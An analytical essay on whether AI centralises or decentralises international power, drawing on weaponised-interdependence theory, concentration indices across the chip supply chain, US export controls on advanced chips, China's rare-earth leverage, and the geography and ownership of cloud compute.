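# How AI may centralise some parts of the international order and decentralise others

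## What centralised and decentralised mean in an international order

An international order is the arrangement of power and rules among states and the companies and institutions that have influence across borders. Its structure has long depended on armies, territory, industry and money. Governments and firms are now coming to depend on artificial intelligence (AI) as well, for intelligence analysis, weapons, software, research and office work. Nobody yet knows how that dependence will shape the structure of world power.

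Whether AI concentrates power depends on which kind of power is meant. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines an unlikely but grave outcome in which human-level artificial general intelligence "radically concentrates the global economy" and breaks democratic institutions. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review of a book of that name, expect that almost anyone could eventually use American or Chinese advances, which they call "a sweeping democratization of power". Carvalho is writing about control of the economy, while Khooshabeh and Underwood are writing about access to a tool. A world in which two companies made all the best AI and eight billion people used it would fit both descriptions.

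### Four questions about any capability

An international order can be centralised or decentralised in who can produce a capability, who can use it, who can cut others off from it, and who sets the rules for it. Production is centralised if few actors can make the capability, control over access is centralised if few can withhold it from the rest, and rule-making is centralised if one body or a small group sets the terms for everyone else. The order is decentralised where many actors can produce a capability or use it without another's permission, or where no single body sets the rules.

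Suppose a company in one country trains a chatbot and sells access to it in a hundred others. Production is centralised, although use is widespread. The company can cut off any customer, and so can the government whose law it must obey. The rules may be set elsewhere, such as in a large importing market that imposes conditions of sale. Now suppose the company makes the model open-weight, which means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Production is still as centralised as before, since no other firm has learned to train such a model. But the company can no longer deny that version to anyone who holds a copy.

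Ereli (2026) bases his argument in *The Compute Hierarchy* on the difference between using AI and producing it. Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. A country with plenty of smartphones and good engineers may still be unable to buy the chips, pay for the data centres or guarantee the electricity. Its citizens may have AI while its government has no leverage over how others build it or whether the supply continues. Ereli concludes that inequality in AI has shifted from access to production, but "shifted" is too strong because his own figures show that access is still very unequal. He cites a United Nations Development Programme report that puts AI use near 5 per cent of the population in many low-income countries, against two-thirds or more in high-income economies.

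The term "diffusion", meaning the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others, needs the same care. Use of an AI service can spread as fast as people can open accounts, but the ability to build a rival service spreads far more slowly because building one requires chips, power, money and experienced staff. A claim that AI "is diffusing" may therefore be true of its use but not of its production.

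Ereli's account of rule-setting borrows a distinction that the British scholar Susan Strange drew in the 1980s between relational and structural power. Relational power is the ability of one state to make another do something, as when a supplier refuses to sell to a customer. Structural power is the capacity to set the framework within which others must act, for example by writing the technical standard that every customer's software has to meet. Those who live under the standard may hardly notice that anyone exercised this power.

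The harm done by denying a target access depends on what the target can use instead. A frontier model is one at or near the best capability available at the time, and the frontier premium is how much more useful the best systems are than open or cheap alternatives. If a free model drafts letters nearly as well as the best one, a ministry that loses the best one has lost little. The same loss could be serious in defending a network against intruders, where a small difference in ability may decide who wins. The premium therefore varies with the task, and a single figure for a whole economy would hide most of what a government needs to know.

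### Polarity, and what a count of great powers leaves out

Scholars of international relations usually describe the structure of the international system by its polarity, the number of great powers in it. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with several is multipolar. In discussions of AI, a middle power is a state other than the United States or China that has substantial technological or economic capacity.

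Polarity is a useful shorthand for questions about war and alliance, but it works less well here, partly because it counts only states. In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued that most analysis of the technological contest between the United States and China is "stuck in a statist paradigm". He proposed the word "technopolar" instead. In a short talk on the essay, *Big Tech's Big Challenge to the Global Order*, he said this meant that large technology companies are themselves geopolitical actors, so an observer who looks only at the United States, Europe and China will miss part of what is going on.

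The scale of private spending on AI gives the complaint some weight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible, in February 2026, that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research and development budgets of nearly every country. It also raises the possibility that companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute. But research spending does not give companies armies, and they still depend on states for licences, land, electricity and courts.

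Bremmer's view has moved in this direction. His original essay described futures in which either companies or states prevailed. In 2025, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he introduced a follow-up essay whose subtitle refers to a "fusion" of technological and state power. If that is right, adding companies to the list of poles will not make the count accurate, because a company and its home government may act together on one matter and against each other on the next. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) notes that states have responded to the companies' position with schemes for "digital sovereignty". Sovereign AI, as the AI version is often called, is a government's effort to keep models, compute or data under its own control.

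Polarity also leaves out how the parts of the system connect. In one bipolar world, each smaller state might buy its AI from only one great power and have no dealings with the other. In another, each might buy from both. A middle power in the second world can respond to a threat by changing supplier, which it could not do in the first, at least not quickly. Describing that difference requires a theory of networks.

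### How control of a hub becomes power over others

Writers on AI most often borrow the theory of weaponised interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in a 2019 article of that name. They claim that the important economic networks have become more lopsided, with connections concentrated in a few hubs. They were arguing against more hopeful accounts of globalisation by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that global networks contain several possible hubs and become less lopsided with time, and by Anne-Marie Slaughter, who described globalisation as a web in which power comes from working with others.

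A network, in their account, consists of nodes (such as banks or internet exchanges) and the ties between them. The number of ties a node has is its degree. As a network grows, degree tends to become very unequal, partly because a newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. A service also often becomes more valuable as more people use it, so users converge on the biggest. Central nodes see more of the network's activity and learn from it, which gives others another reason to connect to them. Hubs also save money. Connecting each of a hundred banks directly to every other would take 4,950 lines, while connecting them all through one central exchange would take a hundred.

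The outcome is a hub-and-spoke network, in which most participants connect through a few central points rather than directly to one another. Such a network can form without anyone planning it, because firms build hubs to cut costs or to win a market. Once a hub exists, it is hard to displace, because a challenger must offer something better and also persuade a great many users to switch at about the same time. Hubs cluster in the rich industrial economies, above all in the United States. Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to the same self-reinforcing growth and partly to timing, since the most recent wave of globalisation coincided with American and Western leadership in the relevant technologies.

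A government with legal authority over a hub can order the hub's operator to hand over records or stop serving someone. Through that operator, it can affect everyone who depends on the hub, including foreigners over whom it has no direct authority. Farrell and Newman distinguish this from two older kinds of economic power. A state with a large market can bargain over access to its consumers, and a state that is another's only supplier of a good can threaten to stop selling it. Authority over a hub goes further because it lets a state watch or interrupt dealings between two other countries.

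Farrell and Newman call watching the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe many. A state that can read what passes through a hub learns about its adversaries' plans and contacts, and may learn more than its own spies could collect. They call interruption the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a point in a network or supply chain whose controller can deny others access. Exclusion from a more efficient hub does more harm, because the excluded party loses the efficiency that drew everyone to it.

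To do these things, a state must meet two conditions. It needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and if there are hubs in different jurisdictions, the states concerned must act together. It also needs domestic institutions that let it give the order: a law, an agency able to enforce it, and no overwhelming resistance at home. The United States and the European Union met both conditions for SWIFT, the messaging system between banks, so they could watch and exclude its users. On the internet, the United States had the institutions for surveillance but not for ordering other states off the network. People discussing AI often name the country where a company has its headquarters but overlook the second condition.

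Farrell and Newman call their two case studies a "plausibility probe". They chose finance and the internet because many people regarded both as models of decentralisation, which makes finding hubs there more striking. But two cases, both with the United States near the centre, cannot show how general the pattern is. Farrell and Newman also state limits to the theory. In their view, oil markets have enough sellers and enough liquidity that no single point controls them, and a state that trades little with the rest of the world gives others little leverage over it.

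Coercion also changes the network. States stay connected to a hub only while they gain more than they lose, so each use of a chokepoint gives its targets, and onlookers who fear they may be next, a reason to build a way around it. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) summarises a warning from Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations that overusing such leverage could erode the foundations of American power. Rivals can also acquire hubs. Farrell argues in *The Weaponized World Economy* that, after two decades as the only country using chokepoints, the United States must now defend itself in a world where others "can leverage chokepoints of their own".

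AI reaches its users in several forms, and each gives the supplier different powers, so Ereli generalises too quickly in calling compute almost a textbook case of both effects at once. A firm that sells chips can refuse the next order but does not ordinarily see what buyers compute on the chips they already have, so its government gains a chokepoint but little surveillance. A firm that runs a model in its own data centre and lets customers query it over the internet can observe the queries and close the account. Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can neither observe the queries nor cut off access.

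### A measure of concentration

It helps to have a number for how unequal the shares in a market or a capability are. The usual one is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use in judging mergers. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the share of the first actor, s₂ that of the second, and so on through all n of them. A monopoly gives 1, and a crowd of tiny actors gives a figure near 0. Take an invented industry in which three companies hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of output. Then

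H = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

If n actors all had equal shares, the index would be 1/n, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal actors that would produce it. Here 1/0.38 is about 2.6, so the industry's three companies are about as concentrated as 2.6 companies of equal size would be. Because squaring gives large shares more weight, a merger of the two smaller companies would raise the index to 0.50.

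The index depends on whether one counts companies or jurisdictions. If all three companies answer to the same government, it is 0.38 for companies and 1 for jurisdictions. The first figure matters to a customer looking for a good price, and the second to a foreign ministry that fears an embargo.

A more serious gap is that a supplier's share of output doesn't show whether others could do without it. Suppose the invented industry also had a small workshop that made a component all three companies need, and that its sales were 1 per cent of the industry's revenue. The workshop would add only 0.01², or 0.0001, to an index of revenue, which would be lost in rounding, but all three companies would have to stop production if it closed. For questions of denial, one therefore has to estimate how long others would take to replace a supplier and how much it would cost them, neither of which can be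 calculated from market shares.

### The layers of AI

AI has suppliers of this kind because it is a stack of separate industries. The bottom layer makes the tools for producing chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only source of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The American firm Nvidia leads in designing the chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC leads in manufacturing them. Data centres house the chips and need large amounts of electricity and cooling water. Cloud services rent out the data centres' capacity. Developers train models on it, and other companies build applications on the models.

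Each layer has its own producers, users and index of concentration, so a single ranking of countries misleads. Ereli arranges states in three tiers: the United States and, with a less complete set of capabilities, China at the top; well-funded builders such as India, the European Union and several Gulf states in the middle; and most of the world's countries below. These tiers fairly summarise who could assemble the whole stack, but they place the European Union in the middle although one of its companies holds the monopoly at the bottom of the stack, and they omit Taiwan. Ereli's advice to middle powers fits the layers better than his tiers do. He tells them to give up on self-sufficiency across the stack and aim for autonomy in chosen parts of it, such as facilities that run models without training them, or models for local languages and legal systems.

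### The claim that power concentrates and disperses at once

The best-known account of how technology can centralise and decentralise at the same time is *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote with Michael Bhaskar. Gardels's *Containing AI In Open Societies* quotes one passage: "The internet centralizes in a few hubs while also empowering billions of people". Suleyman adds that anyone can build a website, but there is only one Google, and anyone can sell a niche product, but there is only one Amazon. He expects AI and synthetic biology to extend this pattern well beyond information. survival8's *The Future of Nations (Ch11)* (2026), a summary of the relevant chapter, gives his examples of both tendencies. He uses the East India Company, which commanded armies and ruled much of India, as an example of a corporation outgrowing states.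 His example of decentralisation is Hezbollah, which is a militia, a political party and a provider of services in Lebanon. Cheap technology may let smaller groups like it govern themselves.

The claim that AI will both concentrate and disperse power fits any outcome. It would hold if five companies came to dominate the world economy, and also if five hundred armed groups acquired capable drones. In *How the AI revolution will reshape the world*, Suleyman (2023) promised "the greatest redistribution of power in history", but a redistribution can run in any direction. Khooshabeh and Underwood took democratisation as the main lesson of Suleyman's book, while a reader who focused on its corporations might have concluded the opposite. *AI's Wave*, an otherwise critical review by Mitcham and Fuchs, quotes the book's defence of its contradictions, which is that an attitude part positive and part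 foreboding is the honest one. That is a reasonable defence of mixed feelings about technology, but it does not help to predict which powers will concentrate.

*AI World Order* (2025), which had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, makes the same two claims and gives examples of each. Its examples of centralisation are authoritarian surveillance, the power of large technology companies and the rivalry between the United States and China. Its examples of decentralisation are autonomous systems, a fragmented information environment and generative tools in the hands of non-state actors. The list is an improvement because a reader can check each item, but it mixes domestic and international power. Surveillance strengthens a government over its own citizens, yet an international order made up of a hundred such governments could still be thoroughly decentralised.

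The objection doesn't apply to Suleyman's examples from the internet, because he specifies what was centralised and what was decentralised. Everyone could publish and sell, while very few companies controlled the search engines and marketplaces and set their rules. Farrell and Newman's account of hubs suggests why the two went together. Each additional seller makes a marketplace more useful to buyers, so wider use builds the hub. Their account also suggests that this connection might fail for AI models that people can run themselves. Growing use strengthens a provider when people must go back to its servers each time they consult a model. But if they can download the model, use can grow without giving the developer any hold over them, although every copy still needs chips to run on.

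## Advanced chips and the export controls on them

Nearly every large AI model runs on chips that a few companies design and make. Since 2022 the United States has used that dependence to keep the best chips from China, in the longest test so far of any chokepoint in AI.

### From design to finished chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the enormous number of multiplications needed to train or run a model. Nvidia designs about 86 per cent of them, according to figures that Akimitsu (2026) collected for a study of AI's supply chains in *Artificial Intelligence*. Like most chip designers, Nvidia owns no chip factory. Chip designers also depend on specialised software, and three companies hold 74 per cent of that market.

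A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine shines a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, the foundry etches the pattern into the surface, and the process repeats for each layer. Shorter wavelengths of light draw finer lines, so the most advanced chips need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Factories in Taiwan, chiefly TSMC's, fabricate 92 per cent of leading-edge chips.

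A processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of this memory, and the largest of the three has about 57 per cent of the market. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does about 90 per cent of this packaging.

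No country carries out every step of advanced chip production at home. The United States leads in design, but denying these chips to China also depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms, and therefore on whether their governments cooperate or American law applies to the firms.

### Concentration layer by layer

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure concentration at each of these steps and in the layers on either side of them, with values as of July 2026. The index runs from 0 to 1, and American competition authorities treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated (1,800 on their scale, which multiplies the index by 10,000).

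| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | 0.11 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms together) | 0.14 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms together) | 0.20 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 0.42 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 0.81 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 1.00 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 0.81 |
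| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 0.98 |

Market data often lump small suppliers together as "others". Akimitsu squares the share of each named supplier and adds nothing for the rest, as if each were negligibly small, so every value is a lower bound. The error is small where one supplier dominates. TSMC's 90 per cent share of packaging gives 0.90² = 0.81, and the index would rise only to 0.82 if a single rival held the remaining 10 per cent.

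Akimitsu's main finding is that the supply chain becomes more concentrated from the finished model back towards the raw materials. If so, regulators who worry about monopoly among model developers have been studying the least concentrated part of the chain.

But part of the rise comes from a change of unit, because Akimitsu counts firms at the top of the table and countries at the bottom. Counted by country, the organisations that produce frontier models score 0.55 in 2026 (a provisional figure), up from 0.30 in 2023, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Cobalt refining scores only slightly higher, at 0.62. Concentration also falls closer to the ground. Graphite scores 0.86 at the processing plant, 0.61 at the mine and 0.18 for reserves. Concentration is greatest at the machines and the refineries, which supports Akimitsu's conclusion that people built these chokepoints and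 did not inherit them from geology. China, for example, refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt but has 1.3 per cent of the reserves.

A monopolist can usually exploit its position by charging more, but that works poorly for an input that costs its buyers very little. If C is the cost of making one unit of a product and p is the price of an input, then

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

where θ is the input's share of the cost. In words, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would add about 0.1 per cent. A factory with no gallium, though, could not make the chip at any price. What gives the supplier of such an input power is the ability to withhold it.

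In *Foreign Affairs*, Fishman argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. Nvidia's share of AI chips and China's roughly 90 per cent share of rare-earth refining both meet that standard, and the US and Chinese governments have now used these chokepoints.

### Denial on paper and in practice

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes this as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. The restrictions applied to chips above certain performance thresholds, so Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. A year later the government tightened the rules to cover those chips. It also extended the rules to countries in the Middle East and to companies headquartered in China but operating abroad.

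The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, days before it left office, with a rule that Kharon, a firm that researches trade and sanctions risks, describes as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. Close allies would have bought chips with few restrictions, most of the world would have bought them within limits, and China and other states under American arms embargoes would have been refused. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the rule also covered the trained parameters of some advanced models.

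On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, but it did not formally replace it until November 2026. Reuters reports that in the meantime companies in Singapore and elsewhere could buy advanced chips without a licence, and that Chinese firms rented them remotely to train and run models. The United States still had jurisdiction over the chips, but it no longer met Farrell and Newman's other condition, a domestic political system prepared to order the restrictions.

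American policy then shifted towards allowing sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could supply China with the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, changed its rules. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that officials would now consider applications case by case, instead of presuming they would be refused.

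Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions for exporting the chips. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff on them because they entered the country on their way to China.

Checks on buyers were weaker. The New York Times visited the address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The property managers had no record of the company, and corporate records tied its owners to an investment firm under American restrictions.

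Far fewer chips reached mainland China than Washington approved. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing also limited imports for its own reasons. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter to late October,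 but then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

### The rule of November 2026

The export controls left a gap because a Chinese firm could rent chips in Malaysia and train a model there without importing anything. BIS (2026) presented its new rule, in force since 19 November, as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

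The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*). For comparison, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that one OpenAI site in Texas had 100,000 newer chips running by December 2025. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products and content, so a Chinese shopping site can keep renting chips for that purpose.

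Exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now also requires a licence, with an exception for certain American-linked buyers. Foundries anywhere need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer has an approved status, which most designers based in Israel cannot obtain automatically. The Commerce Department also said it might impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The governments of the affected countries did not help write the rule, although it determines what their data centres may buy and whom they may serve.

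It also gives the United States some of the surveillance that chip sales ordinarily lack. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and whether any are Chinese-owned or Chinese-controlled. If the data centre will not provide enough information, American officials presume that the exporter knew of a restricted use. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, but it opposes a bill in Congress that would require such checks. In late November Reuters reported that the bill might become part of the annual defence act.

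The earlier controls mostly resembled a supplier's refusal to sell. The November rule regulates what a Malaysian data centre may do for a Chinese customer. This is authority over dealings between two foreign parties, a stronger power that Farrell and Newman associate with hubs. The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

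### What China smuggles and what it makes

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The smuggling figure is necessarily rough because the trade is hidden, but one court case suggests that it is large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. That is slightly more than Nvidia's legal sales of H200-generation products to China in the quarter to October.

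If the institute is right, all other sources supply a little over half of China's AI computing power. Those sources include chips that Chinese companies imported legally and chips made in China, so the domestic share must be lower.

Direct measures of Chinese output are less helpful. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, reported a capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, up about 10 per cent from a year earlier. That total covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, so it is a poor guide to how many AI accelerators the company can produce. The evidence on memory is clearer. The Chinese firm CXMT has started to make HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable.

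### Rare earths and the American retreat of 2025

Rare earths are metals used to make powerful magnets, which go into car motors and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145 per cent, while China's magnet exports fell sharply. Ford had to close its Chicago plant in May, according to Evli's *Mutually assured recession*.

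The United States and China reached a "framework deal" in June. The United States already required suppliers to obtain a licence before serving foreign companies on a restricted list. In September it escalated by extending this requirement to any foreign affiliate at least half owned by listed parties. China responded in October by widening its rare-earth controls and adding controls on industrial diamonds and battery technology.

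Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan at the end of that month. China paused its October measures for a year. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the United States suspended its new rule on affiliates in exchange. The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). China also obtained tariff relief, but not repeal of the 2022 and 2023 chip controls. The H200 decision followed within weeks, but Nvidia had been lobbying for it for months, so it would be rash to attribute the decision to China's pressure over minerals.

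It is also uncertain how much of the rest China owed to rare earths, because the tariffs were hurting American importers too. But The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* describes the controls as a powerful source of leverage that helped to make Washington back down. The closed car plant shows why they were powerful, since a shortage of a cheap component had stopped production of an expensive product, as Akimitsu's analysis of cost shares would predict.

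In their 2025 article *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman say that the period in which the United States faces other states' chokepoints began with the June deal. The events of that year support this. China met the two conditions of their theory because it had jurisdiction over the refineries and a licensing system that could stop shipments. But a refinery is not a hub in the sense used in their first article. China's hold on rare earths is closer to the older power of a sole supplier, so their later argument covers more kinds of coercion than the theory it is based on.

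China's control over critical minerals did not stop Washington from issuing the rule on rented chips days before Trump and Xi met again in November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. About a week later, the ministry nevertheless extended its suspension of a ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only for two months, until 27 January 2027, which keeps up the threat of reimposing the ban. A separate pause on the October rare-earth controls runs to 10 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that the licensing system and the ban on exports for American military use remain in place.

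The United States could in principle build its own sources. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and Western plants process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. To recover it, they would need only extra equipment, whereas a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to production. But private investors know that Chinese producers can undercut them even where building is quick. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up making gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore want democracies to run a common industrial policy for critical minerals.

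### Whether the controls outlast the substitutes

Supporters of the controls expect the equivalent task for chips to take China many years. The Chinese telecom analyst Xiang Ligang partly agrees. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, he names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and thinks the gap between the best Chinese and American models could persist for some time. Chinese companies also report shortages. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company's lack of computing power could worsen over the next two years.

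The opposing view is that the controls help China build substitutes, because they leave Chinese buyers dependent on domestic chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued this, and has an obvious commercial interest in it. But Chinese chipmakers do have customers at home, such as Alibaba, which will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Chen Jing, another analyst in the Global Times article, says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks (running a model after training). Sales for such work give Chinese firms money and experience to improve their next chips.

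China's response to the H200 counts against Huang's argument that selling it chips is enough to keep it dependent. Beijing held back most of the H200s to protect demand for domestic chips. China was promoting its own chip industry before 2022, and losing a supplier has probably strengthened its resolve. If so, the controls did encourage substitution, but lifting them now would not end it. Supporters of the controls therefore have a reasonable case for keeping them, since China will try to replace American chips either way and can do less without them in the meantime.

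Both sides may also be right about different uses. A company can run a trained model on many weaker chips if it accepts higher running costs, but training the largest models requires big clusters that are expensive to build even with the best hardware. China could supply most of its own everyday AI and still depend on foreign chips to train the largest models. In that case, production of the best chips would remain centralised, but cutting China off from them would do much less damage.

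The annual number of usable Chinese accelerators and memory stacks, and the cost of making each, would show which view is right, but total wafer capacity will not. If CXMT still has to discard most of its HBM3 in 2028, the controls will have caused a long delay. A Chinese lithography machine that prints leading-edge chips in commercial quantities would be strong evidence for the other view, as would sales of Chinese accelerators to foreign companies that are free to buy Nvidia's. Sales to captive customers in China reveal little about quality.

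The gap between Chinese and American models is a less reliable test. American efforts to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, are tightening alongside the chip controls and could widen the gap by themselves. DeepSeek has also shown that good methods can make up for some missing hardware. Comparing developers within China would be more informative. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer alternatives to rented computing power. If the smaller developers keep pace with the large ones until November 2026 and then fall behind, the loss of chips is a likely cause.

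## Data centres, cloud services and the data that pass through them

When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the chips are in one country, may belong to a company from a second and are used by a company from a third. Each of the three governments has a different kind of control over them. A map of the world's compute by location therefore differs from a map by owner or by user.

### Where compute stands and who owns it

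Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China 15 per cent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5 per cent. All of Europe's major reported AI data centres together, they found, appeared to have less computing power than the one in Indiana that Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic. The concentration index for countries is

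H = 0.75² + 0.15² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 ≈ 0.59

That is equivalent to about 1.7 countries of equal size, and the remaining tenth would add at most 0.01.

The estimate dates from May 2025, which is old for such a fast-growing industry. According to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI research, the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it would have grown about sixfold between May 2025 and November 2026, so most of today's chips would be newer than the estimate. The American share could have risen or fallen by several percentage points. A large shift towards Europe is unlikely so far, since *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, estimates that Europe will have only about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026. It forecasts almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, assuming that companies and governments build most of what they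 have announced.

Counting by owner gives a different result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. If the other four shared their 46 per cent equally, the five would contribute 0.25² + 4 × 0.115², or about 0.12, to an index of ownership concentration. An unequal split would raise it somewhat. A customer for computing power therefore faces the equivalent of up to nine equal owners, which is a fairly competitive market. But all five companies answer to the American government, wherever their data centres are.

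Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, as Epoch AI points out, so they depend on owners who could in principle cut off their access. Frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

A government that hosts a data centre can tax the operator, inspect the site, insist on a local partner and, as a last resort, close the building. It cannot make a foreign owner send new chips or the next version of a model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and suggest that a country with even a few per cent of world supply could do real harm by taking it offline. The comparison overstates the hosts' power, because oil exporters own their oil and can resume selling it the next year, whereas a host that closes an American data centre is left with ageing chips that operators normally replace every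 three to six years.

### Why countries attach to American or Chinese clouds

Most companies and ministries rent computing from a cloud provider. The only statistical study of why countries end up with American or Chinese providers is *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025). It takes three possible explanations from earlier case studies. The first is economic. Providers build where they have customers, and a country that buys a lot from America will probably want American cloud services too. The second is great-power rivalry, in which Washington and Beijing push their own providers into other countries and drive out each other's. The third is that the governments of those countries choose for themselves and favour providers from states they trust.

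America's allies would be expected to host American clouds whether great-power rivalry or the host governments' free choice decided the matter. The two explanations can lead to different predictions for countries that have clashed with a great power. The great power might use its cloud companies to gain influence over such a country while also pressing it with its navy, whereas a government free to choose would keep those companies out. China, for instance, sponsored an Alibaba data centre in Manila while Chinese and Filipino ships confronted each other at sea.

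In October 2023 the researchers counted every "availability zone", a unit of roughly one to three large data centres, belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 526. The United States had 73 and mainland China 137, while 316 stood in 37 other countries and territories. American providers owned 219 of those 316 and Chinese providers 97. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

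ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ imports + β₂ exports + β₃ cooperation + β₄ conflict

Here p is the probability that a zone in a given country is American. Imports and exports measure the country's trade with the United States relative to its trade with China. Cooperation is 1 for members of NATO and other designated American allies, −1 for countries in the China-led Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and 0 for the rest. Conflict is 1 for countries that have opposed the United States in a militarised dispute since 1990, and −1 for those that have opposed China in one.

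A shift of one standard deviation in imports towards the United States multiplied the odds that a zone was American by 1.46. The same shift in cooperation multiplied the odds by 1.35, and a shift of that size towards conflict with the United States multiplied them by 0.67. Exports made no detectable difference. The overall odds are 219 to 97, so 69 per cent of zones are American. From that starting point, the shift towards conflict would lower the share to about 60 per cent.

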